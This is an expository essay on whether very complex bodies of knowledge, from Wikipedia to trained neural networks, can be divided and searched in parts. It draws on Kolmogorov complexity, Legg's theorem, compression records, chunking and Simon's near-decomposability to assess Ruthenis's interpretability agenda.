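# Whether very complex bodies of knowledge can be understood and searched in parts

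## What it means for a very complex body of knowledge to be divisible and searchable

An encyclopedia, a living cell, a large computer program and a trained neural network all contain far more detail than a person can keep in mind. People can still look things up in an encyclopedia or repair a program because they can work on one part and leave the rest alone. With some very complex systems, a person might have to understand everything in order to understand any part. Which systems divide into parts, and how quickly a searcher can find the right part, are questions for computer science, physics and psychology. They also matter in practice for artificial intelligence. A large neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on billions of numbers, called weights, which an automatic training procedure sets. Interpretability researchers, who try to work out what those numbers do, can study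 a network one part at a time only if it has parts that can be understood separately.

In September 2025, Thane Ruthenis (2025) posted *Research Agenda* on LessWrong, a forum that hosts much of the debate about AI safety. It proposed building a world-model (a representation of how the world is and how it changes) that would exist outside any agent and be written in symbols people can read. Ruthenis compared reading it to learning a vast codebase and a new physics textbook at once, a kind of difficulty people have coped with before. A commenter doubted that a model could be both that powerful and that readable, citing a 2006 theorem by the computer scientist Shane Legg that more capable predictors must be more complex. Ruthenis answered that the theorem concerns only one measure, Kolmogorov complexity, and that something can score high on it and still be separable into parts. Wikipedia is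 far too complex to hold in one's head, but people use it every day because they can retrieve only what they want. Ruthenis added that the world seems to divide into small modules in the same way.

Wikipedia is enough to disprove the strict claim that complex things are never usable. It is weaker evidence against the commenter's milder pessimism, because people wrote Wikipedia for other people to read, and nobody arranges a neural network's weights for that purpose.

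### Kolmogorov complexity

The Kolmogorov complexity of an object is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it. Take two strings of twenty digits:

01010101010101010101

01101000101110010011

The program "print 01 ten times" produces the upper string. The lower string looks like a run of coin tosses, and unless it follows some hidden rule, a program that prints it has to contain all its digits. For strings this short, the difference in length between the programs hardly matters, since the word "print" takes up as much room as anything else. But at a million digits, the program for the pattern has grown only in its counter (the number 500,000 takes nineteen bits to write), while the program for the coin tosses contains about a million bits.

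Most strings are like the lower one, because there are too few short programs to produce them all. There are 2ⁿ strings of n binary digits, but fewer than 2ⁿ⁻ᵏ programs shorter than n − k bits. So fewer than one string in 2ᵏ has a program more than k bits shorter than the string itself. For example, fewer than one in a thousand has a program more than ten bits shorter.

The coin tosses also show that high complexity by this measure is not enough to make something inseparable. A million tosses have about the highest complexity possible for a string of their length, but they are easy to separate because no toss gives any information about another. Anyone can read digits 400,000 to 400,100 without knowing the rest. The digits contain nothing to understand, however, so they are not a model for a body of knowledge.

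The number depends on the programming language, though only up to a constant. Write K_U(x) for the length of the shortest program for x in language U, and K_V(x) for the same in language V. Then

K_U(x) ≤ K_V(x) + c,

where c is the length of an interpreter for V written in U. The interpreter is the same whatever x is, so for large objects the choice of language makes little difference. Ruthenis relies on this. The agenda measures complexity in a language that people can read, such as Python, and if the most compact language for describing the world turns out to be some other one, the translation costs a flat amount.

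The inequality is correct about length, but it doesn't guarantee that a person could read the result. A Python program consisting of an interpreter for an alien language, followed by eight hundred million bits of alien text, would satisfy it. Ruthenis expects the shortest interpreter to be a chain of simple definitions, each building on the ones before, which a person could follow one at a time. That is a conjecture about the world, and it doesn't follow from the inequality.

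No program can compute Kolmogorov complexity for every string. If one could, a slightly longer program could use it to go through all strings in order and print the first whose complexity exceeds some huge number N. Writing N down takes only about log₂ N bits, so for a large enough N this second program is much shorter than N bits. But it would print a string that no program that short can produce, so the first program cannot exist. People can still find upper bounds, because any program that prints a string proves that the string's complexity is at most the program's length, and someone may later find a shorter one.

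### A number for Wikipedia

People have been compressing Wikipedia into smaller and smaller files for twenty years. The usual test file, enwik9, is the first billion bytes of the English Wikipedia as it stood on 3 March 2006; the full text was 4.8 gigabytes, according to Mahoney (2006), in *About the Test Data*. The computer scientist Marcus Hutter funds a prize for compressing enwik9 without loss. The Hutter Prize's *500'000€ Prize for Compressing Human Knowledge* argues that a compressor has to find regularities in its data, and that finding them is difficult in the way research is difficult. For example, according to Mahoney's *Large Text Compression Benchmark*, a good compressor must assign "recognize speech" a higher probability than "reckon eyes peach" so that it can encode the more probable phrase in fewer bits.

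The common program gzip compresses enwik9 from a billion bytes to about 323 million. The latest winner on the prize's list, Vladimir Ivanov's fx2-cmix-T of 24 July 2026, takes 100,424,672 bytes, or about 803 million bits, for the compressed file and the program that unpacks it. Together these form a single program that prints enwik9, so their total length is an upper bound on the file's complexity, up to a constant that depends on the machine running the program.

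Nobody knows how far below this bound the true value lies. The previous winner, dated five days earlier, needed 108,521,870 bytes, so the bound fell by eight million bytes in less than a week, although the text did not change. In *Semi-automated Judging Assistant*, written in August, Bowery (2026), one of the organisers, reported a thirtyfold increase in the rate of entries, so the bound may well have fallen again.

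Some of those 803 million bits encode knowledge and others encode wording, since the file has to be reproduced exactly, down to the last comma. The figure also covers only about a fifth of the encyclopedia as it stood in 2006. It doesn't indicate the size of a modern language model, because the contest's rules nearly exclude such models by counting every byte of the program toward the total. The essay *hutter prize* calculates that if making a model a terabyte larger saved a hundredth of a bit on each byte of text, it would have to compress about 800 terabytes of text before the savings offset the added size.

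The compressed forms of Wikipedia are impractical for looking things up. *tufazip* (He, 2026) describes the clearest case, a program that predicts the text piece by piece using a transformer, the kind of neural network behind current language models. The network keeps training as it works through the file, and the unpacking program repeats the same training, so the finished weights don't need to be stored. The compressed result is 105,388,353 bytes. *One gigabyte of Wikipedia losslessly compressed to 105.39MB* (Downing, 2026) reports that unpacking takes about a week on two Nvidia B200 processors. Because each prediction depends on training over everything before it, a reader who wants an article from the middle of the file has to unpack the whole first half, which takes days, while the same article takes seconds to load on the ordinary website.

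But the plain file and the compressed one have the same Kolmogorov complexity, up to the length of the programs that convert one into the other. Kolmogorov complexity therefore doesn't distinguish a searchable encyclopedia from an unsearchable one, so it can't be used to show that a powerful model must be unsearchable. Ruthenis's answer to the commenter seems to me correct on this narrow point.

The same example poses a problem for another part of the agenda. Ruthenis hopes to get a readable world-model by compression, and argues that the shortest description in a readable language would avoid opaque networks, because every parameter would have to be written out and would make the description longer. Tufazip avoids most of that added length. It stores 4.33 megabytes of starting weights and the training code that turns them into a network of 163 million parameters. This shows that a very short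 description can have an opaque network at its centre, but it does not refute Ruthenis's claim, which concerns the shortest possible description, and nobody has found that.

### Working memory and chunking

People can hold only a few items in working memory while they think about them. The psychologist George Miller put the limit at about seven in 1956, and Nelson Cowan later argued for about four. Neither figure can be compared directly with 803 million bits, however large the gap looks, because an item has no fixed size in bits.

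Few people could repeat the twenty random digits of the coin-toss string above after one hearing. Split into groups of four, the string is 0110, 1000, 1011, 1001, 0011, and anyone who knows binary numbers can remember it as 6, 8, 11, 9, 3. This reduces twenty items to five without losing information or changing the string's complexity. The table that links each group to its number is stored in long-term memory, which has plenty of room. Psychologists call this chunking, and Miller described a colleague who practised it until he could repeat forty binary digits.

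People are limited by how much they must hold in mind at any one step, so the size of the whole does not determine whether they can understand it. Ruthenis describes understanding as a series of such steps, in which people grasp the body through its organs, tissues and cells, or a codebase through its functions. People also work from the whole down to one part. To predict how a geopolitical event will affect an acquaintance at a company, they go from the economy to the company to the person and ignore all the other companies.

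This kind of chunking is more demanding than the trick with the digits. The number 11 preserves everything about 1011, but the word "liver" preserves almost nothing about the liver's cells. It works as a chunk only because a few facts about what the liver takes in and gives out are enough to answer most questions about the body. When the omitted details keep mattering, the chunk fails, however good the person's memory is. Ruthenis's main evidence that such chunks exist for most of what people deal with is human thought, though Ruthenis allows in a footnote to the agenda that some parts of a person's own world-model may be open only to intuition.

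### Decomposable, hierarchical, navigable

Ruthenis calls a world-model well-structured if it has "an organized top-down hierarchical structure" that lets a person who has learned it find specific information quickly. In a reply to a commenter, Ruthenis adds that the world can be split into modules and understood one module at a time. Being quick to search, divisible into modules, and understandable one module at a time are three different properties, and a system can have some of them without the rest.

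A module is a part of a system that can be explained with only a short description of the rest. A module's interface is the short description of it needed to explain the other modules. A system is decomposable if it can be divided into modules so that the whole follows from the modules and their interfaces. For example, a shoebox of receipts is decomposable. Each receipt can be understood on its own, its interface is the total at the bottom, and the year's spending is the sum of those totals. But the receipts are not grouped or ordered, so finding a particular one means looking through half of them on average.

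A system is navigable if searchers can find the item they want after inspecting only a few parts, using only what is visible at each step. A sudoku is navigable because "row four, column seven" leads straight to a cell. But a hard sudoku, at least, is not decomposable. The digit in each cell depends on its row, column and box, and through them on the entire grid, so a solver can't finish one box before going on to the next.

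In a hierarchy, modules consist of smaller modules, over several levels. Anything hierarchical in this sense is also decomposable, but it may not be navigable. For example, a removal firm's warehouse might hold unlabelled cartons inside unlabelled crates inside unlabelled containers. A worker can unpack any carton without reference to the others, but cannot tell which one holds a particular item. A structure drawn as a tree is not necessarily a hierarchy. A company chart may nest teams inside departments, but if every decision involves all the departments, no short account of the rest of the company is enough to explain what one team does.

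Labels would make a warehouse of a million items much faster to search. If the items are sorted into six nested levels, with ten labelled choices at each level, a searcher reads at most sixty labels to find any item. An alphabetical list of a million names can also be searched quickly, even though it has no levels. A searcher can find any name in about twenty comparisons, because each comparison halves the number of names left.

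How easily a body of knowledge can be searched also depends on what the searcher starts with. A printed telephone directory is sorted by name, so a reader can find a person's number quickly but has to read half the book, on average, to find the name that goes with a number. Interpretability researchers often face the slower kind of search, because they start with a behaviour and look for the part of the network that produces it.

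Wikipedia's everyday usefulness is mainly evidence of navigability, since readers find the article they want. Whether they can understand it without reading five others is a question of decomposability, which is also the subject of Ruthenis's claim about the world. A network might resemble the shoebox, with parts that each make sense but no quick way to find the one behind a given answer. It might just as well resemble the sudoku, in which case researchers could quickly find the weights that matter but couldn't explain what they do without describing all the others.

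## What proofs about Kolmogorov complexity imply for understanding in parts

The theorem that a commenter raised against Ruthenis's plan is about programs that predict the next digit of a sequence. Legg (2006), in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, proved that a program able to learn to predict every sequence up to a given complexity must be about that complex itself. The steps of the short proof show why the theorem alone doesn't establish that a powerful predictor is impossible to understand in parts.

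### Legg's theorem

A predictor, in this setting, is a program that takes any finite string of 0s and 1s and returns one digit, its guess at the next. The sequences are endless but computable, which means that some program prints them digit by digit. The complexity of a sequence is the length of the shortest such program. A predictor p learns to predict a sequence x₁x₂x₃… if there is some m such that

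p(x₁…xₙ) = xₙ₊₁ for every n ≥ m.

In other words, the predictor eventually stops making mistakes. This standard is lenient, because the predictor can take a century over each guess and get the first billion wrong, and nobody has to know when the mistakes will end.

Very simple predictors can learn some very complex sequences. A million coin tosses followed by endless zeros have a complexity of about a million bits, but a predictor that always guesses 0 learns the sequence, because it makes no mistakes after the first million digits.

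No predictor learns every computable sequence, however, because anyone can use the predictor itself to build a sequence that defeats it. Each digit of that sequence is the opposite of what the predictor guesses after seeing the digits before it. For example, suppose the predictor guesses whichever digit has been more common so far, and 0 when there is a tie. Its first guess is 0, so the sequence begins with 1. Now 1 is more common, so the predictor guesses 1 and the next digit is 0. That makes a tie again, so the cycle repeats, and the predictor gets every digit of 101010… wrong.

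The defeating sequence is never much more complex than the predictor, because a program can print it by running the predictor and flipping each guess. If ω is the sequence, then K(ω) ≤ K(p) + c, where c is the length of the instructions for running and flipping. Now suppose that p learns every sequence of complexity n or less. It doesn't learn ω, so K(ω) must be greater than n, and

K(p) ≥ K(ω) − c > n − c.

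So a predictor that learns everything up to complexity n has a complexity of about n or more.

Legg also proved that a predictor of little more than n bits is enough. Let h be the number of programs of at most n bits that go on printing forever. A predictor that contains h can run all programs of at most n bits side by side and, after reading k digits, wait until h of them have printed k + 1 digits. Once k is large enough, only the programs that never stop printing reach k + 1 digits. The predictor then picks one whose output matches the digits so far and copies its next digit. There are fewer than 2ⁿ⁺¹ programs of at most n bits, so writing h takes at most n + 1 bits, and the whole predictor takes n + O(log n) bits.

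Almost all of this predictor's length is the digits of one enormous number, h. The rest is the procedure just described. A paragraph is enough to explain it, and a reader can follow it without knowing any digits of h. The predictor is useless in practice, because nobody could find h or wait for its guesses, but it meets the theorem's bound almost exactly.

The paper's other main result is that above some limit on n, nobody can prove that a particular program learns all sequences up to complexity n. This holds in any consistent system of axioms rich enough to express the claim, for much the same reason that no program can compute Kolmogorov complexity. If such proofs existed for a large n, a short program could search for one and print the predictor it was about, which is impossible because that predictor has a complexity of about n. Legg puts the limit at around n = 1000 and concludes that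 people will have to develop very general predictors mainly by experiment. The result rules out proving this sweeping property of a whole program, but it doesn't stop anyone from proving that a sorting routine inside the program sorts correctly.

The theorem also depends on sequences that are extremely slow to compute. Legg shows that one short, fixed predictor learns every sequence whose first n digits take fewer than 2ⁿ steps to produce. It runs all programs of up to n bits for 2ⁿ⁺¹ steps each, finds the first whose output matches the digits so far, and predicts that program's next digit. If the world generates its data within that limit, a short predictor for it exists in principle, though after a hundred digits it would be running about 2¹⁰¹ programs. The theorem applies again if predictors must be about as fast as the sequences they predict, because the sequence that defeats a fast predictor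 takes only slightly longer to compute than the predictor's guesses. So the case for expecting real predictors to be long depends as much on limited computing time as on the complexity of the world.

### The same million bits with different questions

The theorem bounds the length of a predictor but does not determine how the predictor is arranged. Computer scientists can measure arrangement by counting how many stored bits a program must read to answer a question. For a random string of n = 1,000,000 bits, that number can vary widely while the complexity stays the same.

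If each question asks for a single bit, storing the string as it stands is enough, and one read answers any question.

Now let the questions ask for parities. The parity of a set of bits is 1 if the set contains an odd number of 1s, and 0 otherwise. There is one question for every set of positions, so there are 2ⁿ questions. With only the plain string in storage, the question about all the positions takes a million reads. Extra storage helps somewhat. Suppose a designer stores 2n parities, two million bits, choosing them as cleverly as possible, and a program answers each question by combining some of them with exclusive-or (an operation that gives the parity of two bits). Each combination of stored bits answers only one question. If t reads are to be enough for every question, the number of ways of choosing at most t of the two million stored bits must be at least 2ⁿ:

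C(2n, 0) + C(2n, 1) + … + C(2n, t) ≥ 2ⁿ.

This first holds when t is about 220,000. So at least one question needs about 220,000 reads, and nearly all questions need almost that many, because combinations of up to 219,000 bits answer fewer than one question in 2³⁰⁰⁰.

The string has a complexity of about a million bits in both cases, and each kind of question can be described in one line. But an answer in the first case depends on one stored bit, while a typical answer in the second depends on hundreds of thousands and can't be explained by any small part of the store.

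The questions become easy again if people ask for only n of the parities and a short rule picks them out, such as the parity of the first k bits for each k. Storing those n answers in place of the string lets one read answer each question. Recovering bit k of the string still takes only two reads, because it is the exclusive-or of the answers for k and k − 1. *Locality Bounds for Sampling Hamming Slices* (2024) uses this arrangement to store a restricted class of strings in n − 1 bits with two reads per question.

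The parity example is easy to calculate because it allows only exclusive-or. Even if programs may store and combine bits in any way, a counting argument shows that most sets of questions need either nearly enough space to store every answer or nearly the largest possible number of reads, according to *Cell-Probe Lower Bounds via Semi-Random CSP Refutation* (2025). However, *The Hardest Explicit Construction* (2021) noted that nobody had proved any explicit set of questions to be infeasible in this sense, and this was still true in July 2025. Inseparable bodies of information therefore certainly exist and are the majority, but that majority consists of arbitrary lists of questions, which people seldom want answered.

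### Compressed knowledge and noise

Cole Wyeth expects powerful systems to be opaque for a different reason. In *Glass box learners want to be black box*, a LessWrong post which Wyeth introduces as intuitive speculation, Wyeth (2025) argues that someone hoping to write an elegant, readable program for intelligence might well start with a short one, but that what the program learns will end up looking like noise. One reason is Legg's theorem. Another is that a maximally compressed object has no patterns left, since any pattern would allow further compression. If understanding is a kind of compression, then deep knowledge looks random from outside, even though the right machine can run it.

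A commenter on the post expected something similar because the world is complex. The commenter argued that the source code must either contain facts such as "tires are usually black", which would make it enormous and unreadable, or contain a learning algorithm that will discover them. That algorithm may be simple, but a simple learning algorithm also produced GPT-3, which is hard to understand.

The shortest program for anything looks patternless, but people who want to use their knowledge have a good reason to stop short of maximal compression, because an index takes few extra bits. The Hutter Prize winner's compressed Wikipedia is 803 million bits long. A pointer to any position in it takes 30 bits, so an index to a million articles would add 30 million bits, less than 4 per cent. A reader also has to be able to unpack an article without unpacking everything before it. That means giving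 up some of the compression that comes from predicting each article from all the earlier ones, which would probably add more bits than the index.

Mathematicians have shown that some simple kinds of data can be stored in little more than the minimum space and still be searched quickly. According to *Sampling Permutations with Cell Probes is Hard* (2025), a dictionary (a list of keys with a value for each) can be stored so that looking up a key takes a constant number of reads. The extra space needed, in bits, is only a power of the logarithm of the list's length. The paper also covers lists that match n items one-to-one with n others. Stored in slightly more than the minimum space, such a list can be searched in either direction with roughly log n reads, like a telephone directory that can be searched by name or by number. These results concern lookup rather than understanding, since a list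 of keys and values has no workings to understand, but they refute the idea that information packed close to its minimum length must be unsearchable.

Compression can even favour separable structure. Ten colours, ten shapes and ten sizes combine to describe a thousand different objects, and ten letters can form a thousand three-letter names. An arbitrary assignment of a different name to each object takes about 8,530 bits to specify, because there are 1000! possibilities. If each position in the name instead stands for one attribute and each letter for one value, about 68 bits specify the whole scheme. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) proves a general version, in which the bounds on complexity are far lower for mappings built from such rules than for typical mappings. A search for short descriptions would find the rules where the data follow them, and a person could learn the letters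 for colours without learning those for shapes. The 68 bits might look random, but different groups of them would specify different parts of the scheme.

The noise argument also applies only to objects that are maximally compressed, and the weights of a trained network generally are not. For example, Tufazip compresses Wikipedia with a neural network whose 163 million finished weights would fill 326 million bytes at two bytes each. Its compressed file takes up only 105 million bytes and is enough to regenerate all of those weights. The weights may still be impossible to read, but the noise argument would not explain why, because they contain redundancy.

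### Exact explanations and partial ones

Two recent papers apply this kind of reasoning to explanations of AI systems. *The Limits of AI Explainability* (Rao, 2025) treats a model as a function f from inputs to outputs, and an explanation as a simpler function g that approximates it. An explanation counts as understandable if its complexity is below some threshold k. Two of the theorems follow almost directly from these definitions. An explanation that agrees with f on every input is the same function, so it has the same complexity, K(f). And an explanation whose complexity is lower than K(f) by more than a constant must be wrong on at least one input.

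One wrong input in a billion would matter little, but Rao gives a case with far more errors, a random table that assigns 0 or 1 to every string of n bits. With high probability, every explanation much shorter than the table is wrong on at least a quarter of the inputs. The theorem states this for explanations almost as long as the table, but the proof supports it only up to about 18 per cent of the table's length, and the claim is false above about 19 per cent. For n = 20, the table has about a million entries, and any explanation shorter than about 189,000 bits is wrong on at least a quarter of them. Such a table, like the coin tosses, contains nothing to understand, so the result describes a worst case.

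Rao then turns to local explanations, which need to be accurate only near a particular input. Their average error is no greater than the worst error of the best global explanation of the same complexity, because the global explanation can serve as a local one everywhere. A further theorem is meant to show that local explanations can be very short if the model's output changes by at most L per unit of distance between inputs. The complexity of an explanation that covers inputs within a distance r of the chosen one, with a tolerated error of δ, should then grow only with log(Lr/δ).

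The proof works when Lr is no greater than δ. If the output changes by at most 2 per unit of input (L) and an error of 0.1 is acceptable (δ), a single number is accurate enough within 0.05 of the chosen input (r). For wider neighbourhoods, the proof cuts the region into small balls and assumes that a short program can return the right value for each one without storing the values, but it doesn't establish where the program would get them. The proof therefore shows only that the output hardly changes very close to a point, and "the output here is about 0.7" explains little. With the same numbers and ten inputs that each range from 0 to 1, covering the whole input space with Rao's grid method would take 32¹⁰ separate values, or about 10¹⁵.

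A neighbourhood of inputs is also different from a module. A model may use all of its parts on even a tiny region of inputs, and it may use a single module across the entire input space. The theorems are about the total length of an explanation, not how much of it a reader needs at once. An exact explanation of K(f) bits could be a manual with thousands of short chapters that each make sense alone. Rao's conclusion that complex models cannot have exact, understandable explanations comes from equating understandability with a limit on total length, and the facts about chunking give reason to doubt that the two are equivalent.

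Suzuki and Wang (2026), in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, make the same choice more cautiously. They treat shortness as necessary for an explanation to be interpretable, though not sufficient, on the ground that people can read and remember only so much text. They then prove that, up to logarithmic terms,

prediction error + length of a completely faithful explanation ≥ average complexity of a correct output given its input.

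The prediction error here is the logarithm of perplexity, a standard measure of how poorly a model predicts text. Suzuki and Wang conclude that no explanation of a good system in a complex environment can be both interpretable and completely faithful. They recommend explaining only the parts of the system's behaviour that matter for the application.

The inequality is less restrictive than that conclusion suggests. An output's complexity can't be much greater than its length, so the inequality never requires an explanation much longer than a typical output. If a chatbot's answers are about a page long, the inequality alone doesn't rule out a faithful explanation of about a page. There are better reasons to think no such explanation exists, starting with how much knowledge a chatbot needs. The recommendation to explain only the important parts also assumes that those parts make sense without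 the rest. Whether they do is again the question of decomposability, which the inequality doesn't address.

### Separating structure from noise

Kolmogorov complexity counts every bit needed for a description, whether the bit records a law of nature or the result of a coin toss. In 1974 Kolmogorov proposed a way to divide the total into regularity and noise. The description gives a set S that contains a string x, then x's position in a list of S's members. This takes K(S) + log₂|S| bits, where K(S) is the complexity of S and |S| is its number of members. If the total is about K(x), the set captures every regularity in x, and the position is pure noise. Such a set is called a sufficient statistic, a term from statistics. The simplest one is the minimal sufficient statistic, and its complexity is called the sophistication of x.

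The two strings from the start of the discussion of complexity both have a sophistication close to zero. For a million coin tosses, the best set is all strings of a million binary digits, which is easy to describe, and specifying the string's position in that set takes a million bits. For "01" repeated half a million times, the best set contains only that string, so there is no position to specify. *Algorithmic statistics* (Vereshchagin and Shen, 2016) gives an example between these two, a digitised copy of an old, scratched recording. Ideally, the minimal sufficient statistic would specify the music and the general character of the hiss, and the position would record the exact pattern of crackles.

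*An Algorithmic Approach to Emergence* (2022) explains how to picture the dividing line between structure and noise by plotting the size of the smallest available set containing the data against the number of bits allowed for describing the set. While there is still structure to capture, an extra bit can shrink the set by much more than half. Once the structure has been captured, each extra bit only halves the set, because only the digits of the noise are left to list.

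Sophistication is closer to what people mean when they call an encyclopedia complex. But although strings with high sophistication exist, nobody can prove that any particular string's sophistication exceeds a certain limit. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, put that limit at typically no more than a few thousand bits, far below the terabytes of information they attribute to leading AI models.

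The statistic may also capture the wrong thing. Vereshchagin and Shen consider an algorithm that lists all strings up to some complexity in the order it finds them, and cut the list into blocks. The block that contains the recording can meet every requirement for a minimal sufficient statistic. But knowing the block is equivalent to knowing how many strings there are up to a certain complexity, which is a fact about computation in general, not about music. Two unrelated recordings could yield the same "structure". The survey describes this as looking like a failure. One remedy is to accept only sets that can be derived from the string by a short program guaranteed to halt on every input. This excludes some of the unnatural sets, but for some strings no accepted set does nearly as well as the excluded ones.

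Even a perfect measure of sophistication would give only the amount of structure in bits, not how that structure divides into parts. A million bits of structure might be a thousand rules that a student could learn in any order, or one rule that makes no sense until it is complete. Vereshchagin and Shen give a small example of how little we can learn about parts from such numbers. For a random string, one set contains all strings with the same left half, and another contains all strings with the same right half. The two sets have the same complexity and the same size, but they have no information in common.

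Finzi and colleagues make the measure more practical by limiting the observer's computing time. Among programs that run within a time T, they pick the one that minimises its own length plus the average number of bits needed to encode the data using it. They call this program's length epiplexity, the structure that an observer with that much time can extract. The remaining bits count as noise for that observer. For an extreme example, a cryptographic pseudorandom generator is a short program that expands a short key into a long string, which no reasonably fast program can tell from coin tosses. The string's Kolmogorov complexity is tiny, but Finzi and colleagues prove that nearly all of the string is noise to an observer with limited time, and that its epiplexity is close to constant. So a string can look random either because it is incompressible or because the observer lacks the key or the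 time to find its pattern, and we can't tell which from noisy-looking weights alone.

Limits on time can also increase how much information has to be stored. AlphaZero, a system that learned to play board games from their rules alone, ended up as a large network, although the rules and the training procedure are short. By Kolmogorov's measure, the network contains almost no information beyond the rules and the procedure, because an observer with unlimited time could work out all its strategies from them, but a player with limited time has to store the strategies.

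The physicist Charles Bennett proposed measuring the work directly. The logical depth of a string is the least time in which an almost incompressible program can produce it. Without the condition on the program, every string would be shallow, because a program can simply contain the string and print it quickly. If the string has a pattern, that program is compressible and doesn't count. Coin tosses are shallow because their printing program is already incompressible. A repeated "01" is shallow because its short program is fast. The digits of π are deeper because a short program takes longer to compute them. Vereshchagin and Shen show that depth and sophistication give nearly the same curve for every string, but only with time measured on a scale that outgrows every computable function. Computing a billion digits of π takes practically no time on that scale, and the two measures differ at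 realistic speeds.

Bennett's example was an ephemeris, a table of the positions of the moon and planets for every day of a century. It contains no more information than the equations of motion and the starting positions, but it saves its owner from recalculating the daily positions. Tufazip's finished weights are somewhat similar, since they save their owner from repeating the training. An index also saves work, though less of it, because anyone could reconstruct it by reading all the articles.

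## Theorems on weakly linked parts and on finding items with local information

Another group of theorems starts from how the information in something is arranged, which the length of the shortest program for it does not determine. Mathematicians assume that the parts of a system are weakly linked, or that the links follow a certain pattern, and work out how independently the parts behave or how quickly a searcher can get from one to another. Much of this work goes back to Herbert Simon, an economist who also helped to found artificial intelligence. Simon (1962) argued in *The Architecture of Complexity* that complex systems in nature and society are usually hierarchies, and that this is a large part of why people can understand them.

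### The two watchmakers

Simon uses a story about two watchmakers, Hora and Tempus, to explain why hierarchies are common. Each watch has 1,000 parts. Customers keep telephoning, and whenever a watchmaker answers, the unfinished piece he is working on falls apart. Tempus builds each watch in one go, so a call destroys all his work on that watch. Hora builds stable subassemblies of ten parts, joins ten of those into a larger one, and joins ten of the larger ones into a watch, so a call undoes at most the work of joining ten pieces.

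Suppose the telephone rings during one in a hundred of the additions. Let Eₖ be the average number of parts a watchmaker has to add, counting repeats, to finish an assembly of k parts. The watchmaker must finish k − 1 parts and add one more, and one time in a hundred that last addition sends the work back to the start. So

Eₖ = Eₖ₋₁ + 1 + 0.01Eₖ, which gives Eₖ = 100(0.99⁻ᵏ − 1).

For Tempus, k is 1,000 and the average is about 2.3 million additions. For Hora, k is 10 and the average is 10.6, but a watch takes 111 such assemblies, so about 1,170 additions in all. Tempus therefore takes about 2,000 times as long. Simon's rough estimate is 4,000 because he counts only five parts per attempt for Hora. Five is the average number lost to an interruption, but nine attempts in ten succeed and take ten parts.

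The story assumes that stable subassemblies exist, that parts arrive in the right order, and that a large assembly is no more fragile than a small one. Simon admits that this isn't realistic but thinks a more realistic version would favour Hora even more. Simon concludes that, among the possible complex forms, "hierarchies are the ones that have the time to evolve."

The watchmaker argument is about how quickly something can be built. Hora's finished watches might work exactly like Tempus's, and a subassembly that holds together is not necessarily a module that someone can understand on its own. The argument also depends on interruptions destroying unfinished work. Training a neural network changes the weights a little at each step and keeps the changes, so the argument gives little reason to expect a hierarchy there, although there may be other reasons.

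### Near-decomposability

Simon's explanation of why people can understand hierarchies depends on how strongly the parts are linked. His example is a building with perfectly insulated outside walls, well-insulated walls between rooms, and thin partitions that divide each room into cubicles. At first every cubicle has a different temperature. A few hours later, the cubicles within each room are at nearly the same temperature, but the rooms still differ. After several days the whole building is at one temperature. Once the cubicles in each room have evened out, one thermometer per room is enough to predict the remaining temperature changes.

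A system is nearly decomposable if its parts fall into groups, with strong interactions within each group and weak but not negligible interactions between groups. In a table of interaction strengths with rows and columns sorted by group, the large numbers all lie in square blocks along the diagonal, and every number outside the blocks is below some small ε.

Simon and the economist Albert Ando proved in *Aggregation of Variables in Dynamic Systems* (1961) that such a system behaves approximately like a set of independent subsystems combined with a small overall system that has one summary variable for each subsystem. In the short run, each subsystem behaves almost as if the others did not exist. In the long run, it depends on the others only through their summary variables, which are the subsystems' interfaces.

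A chain with four states is enough to show both effects. A token moves at random among the squares A1, A2, B1 and B2, with these probabilities at each step:

| From | to A1 | to A2 | to B1 | to B2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| A2 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| B1 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| B2 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.49 | 0.49 |

If the token starts on A1, its probabilities after one step are 0.49, 0.49, 0.01 and 0.01. After this single step, the two A squares are equally likely, as are the two B squares, and the probabilities within each block stay equal from then on.

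The difference between the blocks lasts much longer. If a is the probability that the token is in block A, then after the next step it is 0.98a + 0.02(1 − a). Each step therefore multiplies the gap between the two blocks' probabilities by 0.96, so the gap halves in about 17 steps (0.96¹⁷ ≈ 0.5). Someone could study block A on its own for the first few steps with only small errors, and could follow the chain for longer using just one number per block.

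A small change to the table shows how a block can matter only in aggregate. Suppose that all of block A's leakage comes from A1, which sends the token to each B square with probability 0.02 and to each A square with probability 0.48, while A2 never sends it out of the block. On the first step, the token has a 4 per cent chance of leaving block A if it starts on A1 and no chance if it starts on A2. After that, if it is still in block A, it is equally likely to be on either square, so the block leaks an average of 2 per cent per step, as before. An observer in block B then needs to know only that average.

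If the probabilities are 0.30 and 0.20 instead of 0.49 and 0.01, the gap between the blocks shrinks by four-fifths at every step, so the blocks are never worth studying separately, even though the links inside them are still stronger than the links between them.

In most systems, the differences inside a block don't vanish exactly and at once, as they do in this one. Hartfiel (1996), in *Proof of the Simon-Ando Theorem*, describes what usually happens in chains of this kind. After a fairly short initial period, it hardly matters where in its block the token started, and from then on only the balance between the blocks changes.

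How weak the links must be depends on the accuracy required. According to Fisher and Ando (1962), in *Two Theorems on Ceteris Paribus in the Analysis of Dynamic Systems*, any standard of accuracy short of exactness can be met if the links are weak enough but still present. Courtois (1975), in *Error Analysis in Nearly-Completely Decomposable Stochastic Systems*, later showed that the error depends on the strongest coupling between groups and on how firmly each group holds together internally.

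Ando and Simon's theorem covers linear systems, in which doubling a cause doubles its effect. Fisher (1963), in *Decomposability, Near Decomposability, and Balanced Price Change under Constant Returns to Scale*, obtained similar results for one class of nonlinear economic models, but there is no such guarantee for nonlinear systems in general. If a room in Simon's building has a sprinkler that goes off at 70 degrees, a little heat leaking through the wall can set it off and flood the room. Paul Cilliers of the University of Stellenbosch objected, in his introduction to a reprint of Simon's paper, that the links that cut across a hierarchy are nonlinear, so their effects are hard to predict. He thought it a little optimistic to assume that they matter less than the rest. Neural networks are also nonlinear, so small weights between two groups of units don't guarantee that researchers can study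 the groups separately.

Simon believed that most things are only weakly connected with most other things, and called this the "empty world hypothesis". He said that very few of all conceivable systems are nearly decomposable, but many familiar ones seem to be. He also saw that the familiar examples may be a biased sample, because people may fail to notice or understand any important complex systems that are not hierarchical. In one of his own examples, the economy, most industries deal mainly with a few others, but consumption is an exception because households buy from nearly every industry.

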